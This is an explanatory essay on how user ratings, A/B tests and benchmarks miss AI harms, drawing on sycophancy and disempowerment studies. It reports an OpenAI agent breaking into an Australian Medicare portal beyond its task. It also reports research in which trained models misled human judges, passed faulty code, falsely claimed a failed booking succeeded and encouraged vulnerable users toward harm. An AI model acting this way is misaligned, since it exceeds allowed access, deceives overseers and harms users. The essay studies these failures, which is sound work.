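On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents that a minister tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent's task was to research medical spending, and OpenAI was running it internally without the usual safeguards of its public models. The agent tried to get non-public data from another health agency and failed. It then got the Medicare server to carry out its instructions, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI says it found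 no evidence that the agent accessed patients' records.

Someone who read only the agent's findings would have seen figures on medical spending. If a benchmark had scored only the accuracy of those figures, the break-in could even have raised the agent's score. Staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, had the most reason to object, but they did not know that the agent had broken in. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's own systems failed to detect it.

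OpenAI discovered the breach by reviewing records of billions of evaluation and training runs. Its security team had documented the incident by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. The company waited another 29 days to email Services Australia, where staff first saw the message the day after it arrived. Later in September the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the situation "obviously unacceptable". He could easily judge it once he knew the facts, but no stakeholder's judgement could have helped to uncover those facts.

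### Rare harm

Users may easily recognise a harm but still not bring it to a developer's attention because it is so rare. A study of conversations with Claude found a severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs in roughly 0.076% of them, or about one in 1,300. A harm that occurred at that rate would appear in 76,000 of 100 million conversations, but a reviewer who reads conversations at random may get through thousands without finding one.

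If p is the share of conversations that contain the harm, the chance that n random conversations contain no case is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding at least one case, this has to fall to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) / ln(0.99924) ≈ 3,940

The reviewer must therefore read about 3,940 conversations and recognise the harm on seeing it. A reviewer who recognises only half of the cases needs to read about 7,900. Finding one case also gives little information about how common the harm is or whether a new version of the assistant has made it worse.

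An A/B test compares versions directly, but it looks for the harm in an average. Suppose 90% of rated conversations with the old version get a thumbs-up, and the old version never causes the harm. The new version is the same except that it causes the harm in 0.076% of rated conversations, and every user who suffers it presses thumbs-down. The approval rate then falls by

0.90 × 0.00076 = 0.000684

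This is 0.068 percentage points, a change from 90% to about 89.93%. A common formula gives the number of rated conversations that each group needs for the test to detect such a difference:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two approval rates. The figure 1.96 limits false positives, so that a test of two equally good versions reports a difference only 5% of the time. The figure 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With the numbers above,

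n = 7.84 × (0.0900 + 0.0905) / 0.000684² ≈ 3,000,000

To detect this fall reliably, a test needs about 3 million rated conversations in each group. If users rate only one conversation in 100, each group needs 300 million conversations in total. A test with 50,000 ratings per group could reliably detect a fall of about half a percentage point, nearly eight times as large as this one.

Detection is also likely to be harder than in this example, which assumes that everyone who suffers the harm objects to it. If approval among these users fell only from 90% to 45%, detecting the harm would take about 12 million ratings per group. If they approved as often as everyone else, the overall approval rate would not change.

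### What training, labels and time can reveal

Defenders of human judgements can reply that judges can be better informed. This is most convincing for errors. An expert in machine learning would have recognised many of the useless fixes that the students tried, just as a pharmacist would notice a wrong dose. There is less evidence that experience with chatbots is enough. Bo and colleagues found that sycophancy did less damage to the beliefs of students who used chatbots often, but neither frequent use nor familiarity with the subject predicted who noticed it. Some students had learned to distrust a gushing tone, which doesn't help when an assistant agrees with them without gushing. Expertise may also protect people less if training teaches models to convince their evaluators.

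Labels can reveal concealed influence, though many people miss or disregard them. In the experiment by Salvi and colleagues, a warning and a label roughly doubled the average detection score. But the share of people who chose a sponsored book fell only from 61.2% to 55.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. A label also requires the company to admit that it is steering people.

Users can sometimes counter the steering themselves. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that adding a short instruction to the user's message removed the bias towards sponsored products in all 12 models tested. The paper makes an exception for harmful sponsored products, for which it says educating users is not a remedy. Users also have to suspect that an assistant is steering them before they will think to add the instruction.

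People can judge an assistant better over time if they notice a change and connect it with the assistant. The participants who talked to the warm versions for a month gradually found them less engaging, so a developer could correct early ratings by asking again later. But someone who has slowly lost interest in friends may never connect that change with the assistant.

None of these remedies would have alerted Services Australia. Its staff already knew that a break-in was unacceptable, but they had no sign that one had happened. Only someone with access to the agent's records could find the breach and tell them.

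Reviewers also have to search for rare harms. If a program could pick out a set of conversations in which one in ten contained the harm, a reviewer would need to read only 29 of them, instead of 3,940 unfiltered ones, for a 95% chance of finding a case. But whoever builds the program must already know roughly what the harm looks like.

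## Harms that users approve of

A person can read an answer in full and approve of what makes it harmful. The woman who quarrelled with her sister could see that the assistant had taken her side, and she pressed thumbs-up for that reason, so her rating did not reveal the problem. Researchers have looked for this kind of approval in experiments on advice, in real conversations with Claude and in a comparison of benchmark scores with user ratings.

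### Advice that takes the user's side

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 language models endorsed what a user had done. They took 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. Readers had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average. One poster had hung rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins. According to the technology news site The Decoder, the most popular human reply said that visitors to such a park should take their rubbish with them. GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and said it was unfortunate that the park had provided no bins.

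A second group of readers would probably have disagreed with some of the forum's verdicts, so 51% somewhat overstates the models' errors. But the models also endorsed users more often than human advisers did on ordinary requests for advice. The pattern held when the researchers used crowd workers' judgements instead of the forum's. Overall, they estimated a 49% difference between models and humans in how often they endorsed users.

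Strangers on the internet may also be the wrong comparison. Simanaitis (2026), in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, quotes a letter to the journal *Science* in which Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University points out that people flatter each other too, and that online comments may not capture how they behave in real social situations. A friend might have been as soft as GPT-4o was on the person who hung up their rubbish. The researchers' reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, accepts that no single human baseline is right, because people use an assistant as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider. They chose judges with no stake in the dispute because many users expect neutrality from an AI. The researchers tested the effects of such advice on people separately, so the disagreement over how unusual the models' behaviour is doesn't affect those results.

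Three experiments compared the effects of sycophantic and critical advice on 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined they had written a forum post that readers had condemned, and read an answer that either supported or criticised them. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Afterwards, participants rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. The table shows how much higher or lower these ratings were after sycophantic advice than after critical advice.

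| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, with advice supposedly from a person or an AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Participant's own dispute, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had received critical advice, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received sycophantic advice.

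Yet participants rated the sycophantic answers 9% to 15% higher in quality. They trusted the source more and said they would be more likely to return to it with similar questions. They rated the same advice lower when they believed that an AI, rather than a human, had written it, but it changed their view of the dispute just as much.

The size of these effects depends on the comparison. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in an earlier version of the paper that, in the live chat, they instructed one chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as unreasonable, unjustified and morally unacceptable. There was no neutral chatbot, because people often read neutral answers as quiet support. Some of the difference may therefore come from harsh criticism rather than flattery, and people might give low ratings to a chatbot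 that condemns their real conduct for reasons unrelated to honesty.

The live chat also doesn't show who was right. Some participants may have had nothing to apologise for, in which case the critical chatbot misled them. The imagined disputes are better evidence of harm, because independent readers had found fault with the person whose place the participants took. However, nobody's relationship was at risk in those disputes.

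A later experiment compared sycophantic AI with neutral AI and found less harm. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) report on 1,099 participants who had one conversation about a conflict with either a sycophantic or a neutral AI. The two groups did not differ in how much they blamed the other person, and the sycophantic group was no worse at taking that person's perspective. Cheng and colleagues measured different outcomes, so the two results could both be correct. But they suggest that flattery does less harm compared with a neutral answer than with a critical one.

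It is also unclear whether participants in the original experiments weighed the sycophancy and decided they liked it, or didn't recognise it. Stanford (2026) reports that they described the sycophantic AI as objective as often as the critical one. Dan Jurafsky, the senior author, says that users know models flatter them but don't realise that the flattery makes users "more self-centered, more morally dogmatic". Telling people what they missed might change their ratings if ignorance is the whole explanation, but it won't if they already know and approve.

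Another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues comes closer to testing what people prefer when they can compare chatbots. Five hundred participants had short conversations with three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging. After trying all three, they chose the one they most wanted to continue talking to. They chose the sycophantic chatbot 54.6% of the time, compared with the 33.3% expected from an even split. People who chose it were more likely to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice.

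### Approval in conversations with Claude

People who seek advice may rate it differently from people who are given it in an experiment. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined real conversations with Claude for disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation distorts a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. An assistant might confirm a user's suspicion that relatives are spying on her, call her partner "toxic" when she asks for its judgement, or write a break-up message that she sends word for word.

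A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, graded each conversation as having no, mild, moderate or severe potential of each kind. In 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, severe potential was rare, but about 8% of the conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential. Users usually asked "what should I do?" or "am I wrong?" and accepted the answer.

The researchers then applied the same grading to more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. They compared the approval rate in each group with the rate for all rated conversations.

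| What the grader found | Approval rate |
|---|---|
| Moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs | Above average |
| Moderate or severe potential to distort value judgements | Above average |
| Moderate or severe potential to distort actions | Above average |
| Signs that the user had adopted false beliefs | Above average |
| Signs that the user's value judgements had become distorted | Below average |
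| Signs that the user had taken actions at odds with their values | Below average |

The top three rows show that thumbs-down ratings are a poor way for a developer to find these conversations. Subject matter doesn't explain this, because the researchers found the same pattern within each subject.

In the other three rows, approval seems to disappear once people act on bad advice, except where they still believe something false. Part of that pattern comes from how the grader recognised each group. It often identified distorted actions by expressions of regret, such as "it wasn't me" from someone who had sent a message that Claude drafted, and people who say they regret a conversation will naturally rate it badly. Users who acted against their values but never mentioned it would not be in that group. Similarly, one sign of an adopted false belief was a grateful remark such as "you've opened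 my eyes", and grateful people tend to press thumbs-up. The comparison shows that some users regret following Claude's advice, but not how many of those who follow it will later disapprove.

The exception for false beliefs is still important because users' own judgements will not reveal a harm that consists partly in believing the assistant was right. Some of the users who held false beliefs ended relationships, confronted supposed conspirators or lost money, and most kept those beliefs.

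The approval rates have other limitations. A thumbs-up applied to a whole conversation, so a user might have approved of 50 useful messages and overlooked one bad one. Users also didn't see an alternative answer, which they might have preferred. Anthropic also notes that people probably rate unusually good or bad conversations more often.

The grading could also be wrong. The model came within one level of a human's grade more than 95% of the time, but that is a lenient test when there are only four levels. Under this test, "moderate" and "mild" count as agreement, yet the approval figures depend on the distinction between them. Random mistakes would mostly make a real difference look smaller. It would be more serious if the model graded conversations more harshly when users sounded enthusiastic, because that alone would produce the link with approval.

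Disempowerment potential is also different from harm. A patient who follows a doctor's advice gives up some control and usually benefits. Similarly, some of the users who asked Claude what to do may have approved of its advice because it was good.

### A preference model's choices

User ratings matter beyond detection because developers can train preference models on them. Sharma and colleagues tested whether one preference model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, would steer an assistant away from disempowering ones. They invented 360 conversations likely to provoke disempowering answers and used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to generate 32 responses to each. They then used the preference model to select the highest-scoring response from sets of increasing size.

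If the preference model had penalised disempowerment, larger sets would have helped, because they would have been more likely to include a response that wasn't disempowering. Suppose each response independently has a 50% chance of being disempowering. A preference model that always scores disempowering responses below the others will pick one from a set of eight only when all eight are disempowering, which happens 0.5⁸, or 0.4%, of the time. If the model's scores are unrelated to disempowerment, it will pick a disempowering response half the time, however large the set is.

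The real preference model behaved more like the inattentive one. As the sets grew, the share of disempowering choices changed little. This is better than the raw thumbs ratings would suggest, since those favoured disempowering conversations, but this preference model would still have given little protection. The test used deliberately difficult prompts, and the grading model sometimes classified similar responses differently, so the result doesn't show how Claude behaves in ordinary use.

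### Benchmark differences that users did not report

The studies by Cheng and Sharma compared people's approval with experimental outcomes and with grades for transcripts. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared it with benchmark scores. They used instructions to give one language model, GPT-5.4-mini, three personas. The objective persona put accuracy before agreement, the softly sycophantic one looked for reasons to support the user, and the strongly sycophantic one agreed even when the facts contradicted the user. A baseline had no persona instructions.

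One of the benchmarks, TruthfulQA, contains questions that people often answer wrongly. The researchers had a simulated user repeatedly challenge the model's answer in favour of a wrong or alternative one, and recorded whether the final answer was correct. Another test presented each of 1,591 disputes twice, once from each side, and counted how often the model told both parties they were not at fault.

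| Version | Correct after pressure | Cleared both parties | Correct on general knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | 19.4% | 53.0% |
| Baseline | 59.6% | 24.6% | 54.3% |
| Softly sycophantic | 44.7% | 40.7% | 53.6% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | 62.7% | 53.6% |

The general-knowledge questions didn't include a user's opinion, and all four versions did about equally well on them. A developer who used only that test would have seen no problem. The versions differed clearly on the other two tests, and the test with the two-sided disputes would be a fair way to assess the advice about the sisters.

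The researchers then assigned 200 people at random to one version each. Participants discussed three policy questions with their version, including whether a four-day working week should become standard, and rated it on five-point scales. They gave the objective persona an average of 3.66 for respectfulness and the strongly sycophantic one 4.47. They were less satisfied with the objective persona than with any other version, and trusted it less than the baseline.

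The researchers found no significant differences between the baseline and either sycophantic persona on any of these ratings, even though the baseline had kept the right answer under pressure nearly seven times as often as the strongly sycophantic persona. One reason may be that the baseline was already quite agreeable. On one set of questions, it took the user's stated side 71.7% of the time, where 50% would have been neutral.

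The ratings don't show that people preferred wrong answers. Participants discussed policies on which reasonable people disagree, while the accuracy scores came from factual questions that no participant saw. The instructions also changed the assistant's tone along with how much it agreed, so people may have liked an assistant that disagreed just as often but more graciously. Cheng and colleagues varied tone separately in one of their experiments, and people still rated sycophantic advice higher, so tone is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But that advice concerned personal disputes, where criticism may hurt more than in a discussion of plastic bags.

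The study also didn't detect any harm to the participants. About 37% of discussions changed someone's opinion, with no significant difference between versions. A separate group of 198 people wrote two emails and revised them with feedback from one of the versions. Their emails improved by 0.24 to 0.34 points on a scale from 0 to 5, and the final quality, graded by another language model, did not differ significantly between versions. On a task that easy, an assistant that praises people's drafts may do them little harm. The benchmarks therefore identified a tendency that could do damage elsewhere, and the most accurate version ranked last in the ratings, but neither of these two studies showed that the tendency harmed participants.

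### When a detector points the wrong way

A detector that flags harmless answers at a higher rate than harmful ones causes a different problem from a weak detector, because reviewing the answers it flags uncovers fewer harms than reviewing answers at random. In the earlier invented example of 1,000 answers, suppose that users flag 90 of the 900 harmless answers but only 5 of the 100 harmful ones. A reviewer who reads all 95 flagged answers will find 5 harmful ones, whereas 95 answers picked at random would contain nine or ten on average.

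Examining the answers with a thumbs-up instead would barely help the developer find harmful ones. In this example, 95 of the 905 answers with a thumbs-up are harmful, or 10.5%. The rate for all answers is 10%, and the two are close because users also approve of most good answers. It is therefore much easier for thumbs-down ratings to mislead the developer than for thumbs-up ratings to help find harms.

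The more serious damage occurs when developers use ratings to choose between versions. Suppose that an old version of an assistant takes sides unfairly in 5% of conversations and a new one does so in 10%. Users approve of 92% of the unfair conversations and 88% of the others. The approval rates are then

old version: 0.05 × 92% + 0.95 × 88% = 88.2%

new version: 0.10 × 92% + 0.90 × 88% = 88.4%

With 10,000 ratings for each version, the new one will score higher about two times in three, and with 400,000 each, more than 99 times in 100. More data therefore makes the developer more confident in the more harmful version, much as good A/B results helped persuade OpenAI to release its April 2025 update of GPT-4o. If the ratings were unrelated to the harm, the developer would choose the safer version half the time, however much data there was, and if they were weakly related to it in the right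 direction, more data would improve the choice.

Training on the ratings can repeat the error many times. Each round makes the assistant slightly more likely to do what users approved of in the previous round, and their continued approval makes this look like progress.

All this assumes that these conversations are harmful. A defender of user ratings can reply that if people consistently approve of something, the researchers may be wrong to call it harmful.

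### The case for believing the user

Unlike the developer, the woman knows her sister, and she may have put up with decades of unkindness that she didn't describe to the assistant. Cheng and colleagues treat a lower willingness to apologise as a bad result, but some people apologise too much, especially to those who mistreat them. Advice that made such a person more certain of being in the right could help them a great deal.

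Comfort is also a benefit in itself. Someone who wants to be heard after a bad day can reasonably prefer a sympathetic listener to a critic. Meng warns in the same letter that reducing sycophancy might make assistants seem less empathetic and less usable. If people then stopped using them for support, some would talk to a friend instead, but others would have nobody else to turn to.

A developer who overrules users for their own good can harm them too. Sharma and colleagues also argue that an assistant which replaces a user's values with its own risks disempowering them, even when the aim is to help. Earlier technology researchers treated people's reluctance as an error to correct, and treating all approval of an agreeable assistant as an error would be a similar mistake.

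These arguments are strong when the user knows what she is getting and bears the consequences herself. They are weaker in the case of the two sisters, because the woman can't waive her sister's interests by approving of the answer, and her approval doesn't show that she got what she wanted. She had asked whether she was right. If the assistant would have said yes to either sister, its answer gave her no information about that, and she approved of it only because she thought it did. Respect for her wishes is then a reason to object to the answer. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey by Coelho and Hale in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value they expected of AI. Someone can sincerely believe that an assistant should tell the truth and still rate one highly that didn't, if they never find out.

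### Regret and the timing of ratings

Asking people again later can challenge their approval without imposing someone else's values. Some users changed their minds after sending Claude-drafted messages to partners, relatives or people they were attracted to, and said things like "I should have listened to my own intuition". These complaints appeal to the users' own standards, so they aren't paternalistic.

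A rating given on the day of the conversation comes too early to record such regret. The developer may not hear of it later either, because the user would have to return to the same assistant, often to the same conversation, and most people who have just ruined a friendship are preoccupied with more urgent problems. Sharma and colleagues found signs of distorted actions in 0.018% of the 1.5 million conversations, about one in 5,600, and regard their figures as likely lower bounds for this reason.

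Users' later judgements aren't always better, though. A man who leaves a violent partner on an assistant's advice may regret it that night and be grateful a year later. A developer who asked him only the next morning would wrongly conclude that the advice was bad. People also regret good decisions that turned out badly. A patient whose operation fails may wish they had never asked the assistant about it, even if it correctly told them the operation had a 95% chance of success.

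Regret is most informative when it includes a reason someone can check. "The message didn't sound like me, and I sent it because Claude told me to" identifies something the assistant did, while "The message made her angry" might only describe bad luck. The absence of regret is harder to interpret. It could mean that the advice was good, that the user never learned of the harm it did, or that the harm itself prevents regret, as with those who came to believe in conspiracies.

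### What an informed user would approve of

Another proposal is to rely on what users would accept under ideal reasoning conditions. If the woman would have withdrawn her approval after learning that the assistant agreed with whoever was asking, her thumbs-up was a mistake by her own standards.

In the earlier version of their paper, Cheng and colleagues suggest that people's preferences may shift once they recognize the chatbot's sycophancy, just as people lose trust in a friend whose praise turns out to be insincere. Their experiments didn't test this, since they explained the deception only after collecting the ratings. An easy test would be to tell half of the participants beforehand that the chatbot had instructions to side with them.

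But there are signs that some people would approve anyway. Some of the Reddit users who recognised ChatGPT's flattery valued it as emotional support. And the participants who preferred the sycophantic chatbot to two others had tried all three, although they couldn't have known how weeks of such conversations would affect them. In a three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues with 1,364 people, those who talked to a sycophantic AI found the conversations more helpful and felt better after them than those who talked to a neutral one. They also reported being less satisfied with their real social interactions, by 0.19 points on a seven-point scale. Some people might knowingly accept this small loss in exchange for the comfort, but nobody has asked them whether they would.

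The proposal also has a weakness in principle, because nobody can observe what a perfectly informed person would want. Someone has to guess, and they may be tempted to assume that an informed user would agree with them. The guess is safest when the missing information is specific. Almost anyone would stop approving of a drug dose on learning that it was wrong, but it is much less certain that everyone who learned about the social effects of a flattering assistant would give it up.

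### Preferences that adapt

Even full information may not be enough if a person's circumstances have shaped what they want. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the political theorist Jon Elster used the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. If the fox no longer wants the grapes, a theory that measures welfare by satisfied preferences implies that he loses nothing by going without them. Elster called such preferences adaptive. He distinguished them from desires that people change deliberately, since the fox doesn't choose his new attitude and isn't aware of how he came by it.

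The philosopher Martha Nussbaum applied the idea to poverty in *Women and Human Development* (2000). She described malnourished women in a village in southern India without a reliable supply of clean water. Before a government programme reached them, they had apparently felt no anger about their situation because they knew no other. Asking them whether they were satisfied would not have revealed the harm. Nussbaum concluded that a society needs some account of what people should be able to do and be, such as being in good health, that doesn't depend on their current satisfaction.

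Someone who praises an assistant as the only one who understands her may be in a similar position. Sharma and colleagues found that among conversations showing moderate or severe dependence on Claude, about a quarter came from users whose other sources of support had collapsed. These users may sincerely approve of the assistant, but mainly because they have nothing better. The assistant can also contribute to the adaptation. In the three-week study, people with the neutral AI rated themselves 0.56 points better understood by other people than by the AI. With the sycophantic AI, the gap was 0.13 points, and this narrowing statistically accounted for part of their lower satisfaction with social life. They spent as much time with others as before, so the change was in how they judged that time. If this change continued, asking a user again after a year would not correct her rating of the assistant,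 because her standard of comparison would have fallen too.

This argument can dismiss reasonable approval too, because people constantly adapt to their circumstances, often wisely. A man who can no longer leave his house and comes to enjoy his evening conversations with an assistant has made the best of a bad situation. It would be cruel to discount his enjoyment because he would have preferred company. Nussbaum accepts that some adaptation is harmless, and would ask whether the man has lost something that everyone ought to have. If the assistant encourages him to turn away a neighbour who offers to visit, his approval is arguably adaptive in the troubling sense. If no neighbour has offered, the problem is his lack of visitors, which rating the assistant lower would not fix.

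## How judgements are biased or manipulated

A user may see that an answer is harmful and blame the assistant, yet the developer may still receive a distorted version of her judgement. This is often unintentional, since she may not rate the answer or the form may have no question about the harm. But training can also make a model better at winning approval it doesn't deserve, developers can publish only their favourable results, and outsiders can cast false votes.

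### Who rates, and which question they answer

*Reading Between the Lines* (2025) covers nine weeks of conversations with Cider Chat, a coding assistant. The 372 sampled users had about 6,300 conversations and used the thumbs buttons in only about 120 (2%) of them.

This would matter less if the people who rate were typical. Suppose that 90% of conversations satisfy the user, and that satisfied users rate 1.5% of the time but dissatisfied ones 6.5%. The approval rate is then

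(0.90 × 1.5%) / (0.90 × 1.5% + 0.10 × 6.5%) = 1.35 / 2.00 = 67.5%

The developer sees a 67.5% approval rate for an assistant that satisfied 90% of its users. If dissatisfied users closed the window instead of rating it, the approval rate would overstate satisfaction.

Sharma and colleagues advise against comparing absolute rates in Claude's thumbs data with those in ordinary traffic, but consider trends over time informative. That is reasonable as long as similar people keep rating, but a redesign that makes the thumbs-down button easier to find could produce a trend by itself.

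Developers can also look for signs of satisfaction in what users type next, but those messages are skewed too. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that users' later messages often contained negative feedback but rarely positive feedback, perhaps because satisfied users have little reason to write again. A good check is to ask users to rate randomly selected conversations they have had, then compare their answers with the ratings other users volunteered. Some of the users asked will decline, but the developer will know how many.

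The form of the question also affects people's judgements. In *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models* (2025), a language model interviewed people about a chatbot they had just used. When it asked them for a score, many gave a perfect 5. The scores a program derived from their interview answers were more spread out, with a significant share of 1s and 2s. The program may have treated some mild complaints as serious ones, but people can easily give a 5 out of politeness and then mention a fault when asked. The woman who quarrelled with her sister might call the answer helpful but, if asked what was missing, say that the assistant never asked about her sister's side.

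If a survey put that second question first, her score might fall. The order of two answers on a screen can also affect which one people choose. Developers can test for both problems by randomly splitting users into two groups and giving each a different wording or order. If the groups' judgements differ, they partly reflect the wording or order.

### Style and loyalty

Compar:IA, a website backed by the French government, shows users two anonymous answers and asks which they prefer. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) examines about 137,000 of these votes, covering 116 models, for features of presentation associated with winning. Many of the links between votes and formatting, length or language overlap. For example, answers with many headings are usually long, so voters who seem to prefer headings may actually prefer longer answers.

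When Chatbot Arena, a larger site of the same kind, adjusted its rankings for length and formatting, the order of the models changed. But the adjustment can't show whether style misled voters or helped them. One answer may be longer because it includes a warning that the other left out.

To test whether length influences raters' votes, an experimenter can rewrite an answer at twice the length without adding any facts, then ask raters to choose between the versions. If they prefer the longer one, length is influencing their votes. To test the effect of confidence, the experimenter can put the same mistake in a hesitant answer and a firm one, show each to a different group, and compare how many people notice it.

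Ratings may also reflect loyalty to a product. *Artificial Aesthetics* (2026) asked people to bid for texts by four leading models and labelled the models A to D so that the bids would not reflect the brands. Some users are strongly attached to a particular model. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model in August 2025, users campaigned under the hashtag #keep4o. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, attributes the resistance to people having built their work around GPT-4o and to many having become attached to it as a companion.

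Someone who misses an old model may give any replacement low ratings, even when its answers are safer. To measure this bias, a researcher could show the same answers to two random groups and tell only one group which model wrote them. The difference between the groups' ratings is the effect of knowing the model's name. Hiding the name works less well with devoted users, who may recognise a model by its style.

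### Training against the judge

Biases like these do more damage when developers train a model on people's approval. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses a preference model to score answers. An answer can score well because it is right or just looks right. If accuracy is hard to improve, training may instead make mistakes harder to notice.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with small models that are now old. One model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers. The researchers trained it with either a preference model built from Chatbot Arena votes or one that imitated people's judgements of such arguments. They rewarded another model for writing programs that passed the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple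 tests.

Then 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students had ten minutes to judge each program. They earned more money for correct verdicts.

| Task and training | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Stories, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% |
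| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three, but the judges' sensitivity fell sharply. In the second row, they rejected 59% of wrong answers before the training and 35% after it. The trained models supported wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and wrote faulty programs that passed the judges' own tests. A developer who measured the judges' sensitivity before training would therefore have overestimated how many mistakes they would catch afterwards.

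However, the experiment had serious flaws. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined its code and found that it cut the stories short during training. In 86% to 88% of cases, the remaining text was not enough to determine the answer. The preference models were given none of the story, so they could reward a plausible argument but couldn't check it. When the critics re-ran the training, the model learned to give the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

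They then supplied the full stories, switched to a newer model and made some other changes. This time, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, rather than stagnating as the reward increased. They did this for only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the tests with human judges. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, the model learned little, though its accuracy still didn't fall as the reward rose, so the original pattern seems fragile.

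Another version of the critique, *Is the evidence in Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans*, includes a reply from the original researchers. They say that cutting inputs short is common, and that they withheld the story from the preference model because real people can't check a long text in a few minutes. The second point has some force, since users often approve of advice they can't check, but it doesn't justify hiding most of the story from the model that has to answer. The criticism applies less to the programming result. The software also cut off about a third of the programming problems, but the critics say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

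The human judges approved more of the wrong answers, whatever made those answers persuasive. The study therefore shows that training a model can make people worse at judging its answers, but it is poor evidence that ordinary training usually does. Developers can check for this effect by keeping some questions with known answers out of the training and having people judge the model's answers to them before and after training. If approval rises and accuracy doesn't, the model has become better at persuading the judges.

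### Models that treat some users differently

Users usually reveal more about themselves in conversation than paid raters do, so training on users' ratings can teach a model to behave differently with different people. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) demonstrated this with simulated users. The researchers had a small model converse with other language models, which played the users and rated it. They then trained the small model on those ratings and repeated the process.

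In one set-up, simulated users told a chatbot therapist about urges to do things such as take drugs or steal. Some users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and rewarded it for encouraging them to act on these urges. The rest rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were gullible or dependent, the model learned to encourage them while giving the others sound advice.

In another set-up, the chatbot tried to book a trip and the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure, and they tended to give a thumbs-down when the chatbot admitted it, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. The researchers then had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the false claims, but the chatbot began to talk users out of the trip, for example by mentioning bad weather.

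Benchmarks mostly missed these changes. Scores on two sycophancy tests and a toxicity test often stayed about the same, and when only 2% of users were susceptible, the scores did not differ from the original model's. Adding ordinary safety data to the training improved some scores but removed little of the harmful behaviour. User ratings and benchmarks can therefore both miss the same harm, because the affected users approve of the behaviour and the benchmarks don't simulate those users.

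The study used simulated users, and the researchers scripted how the susceptible ones reacted. They found similar behaviour when they trained models from another family, again with simulated users. The results show what training could do if some people rate this way, but not how many people do. Carroll worked on both this study and the critique of Wen and colleagues, which accepts that training on user ratings has led to misleading behaviour in real products. OpenAI's thumbs signal for GPT-4o probably had a similar but milder effect.

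A tester who writes only as a confident professional will not find behaviour that targets other kinds of users. To expose it, testers can send the same request from two invented users, one independent and one who relies on the chatbot for every decision, and compare the advice. Some differences will be appropriate, since a dependent person may need gentler wording. But tailoring does not justify warning one user about a drug and encouraging the other to take it.

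### Developers who choose what to show

Developers can also influence ratings more directly by choosing which version of a model people judge. *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* reports that in April 2025 an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick took second place on Chatbot Arena. This version was tuned for conversation and differed from the model Meta had released. The site's operators published more than 2,000 of its comparisons, and according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), these showed long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons.

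The released model later ranked 32nd, according to a user's post cited in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. Style may not explain the whole gap, since the tuning could have changed other things too. But anyone who chose the released model because of the high rank was relying on votes for a different version.

Meta said it experiments with many versions and that this one was tuned for chat. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the site did not expressly forbid customised versions, and that Meta had labelled this one "Experimental". The site's operators replied that Meta should have made the customisation clearer and that they were updating their rules (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025).

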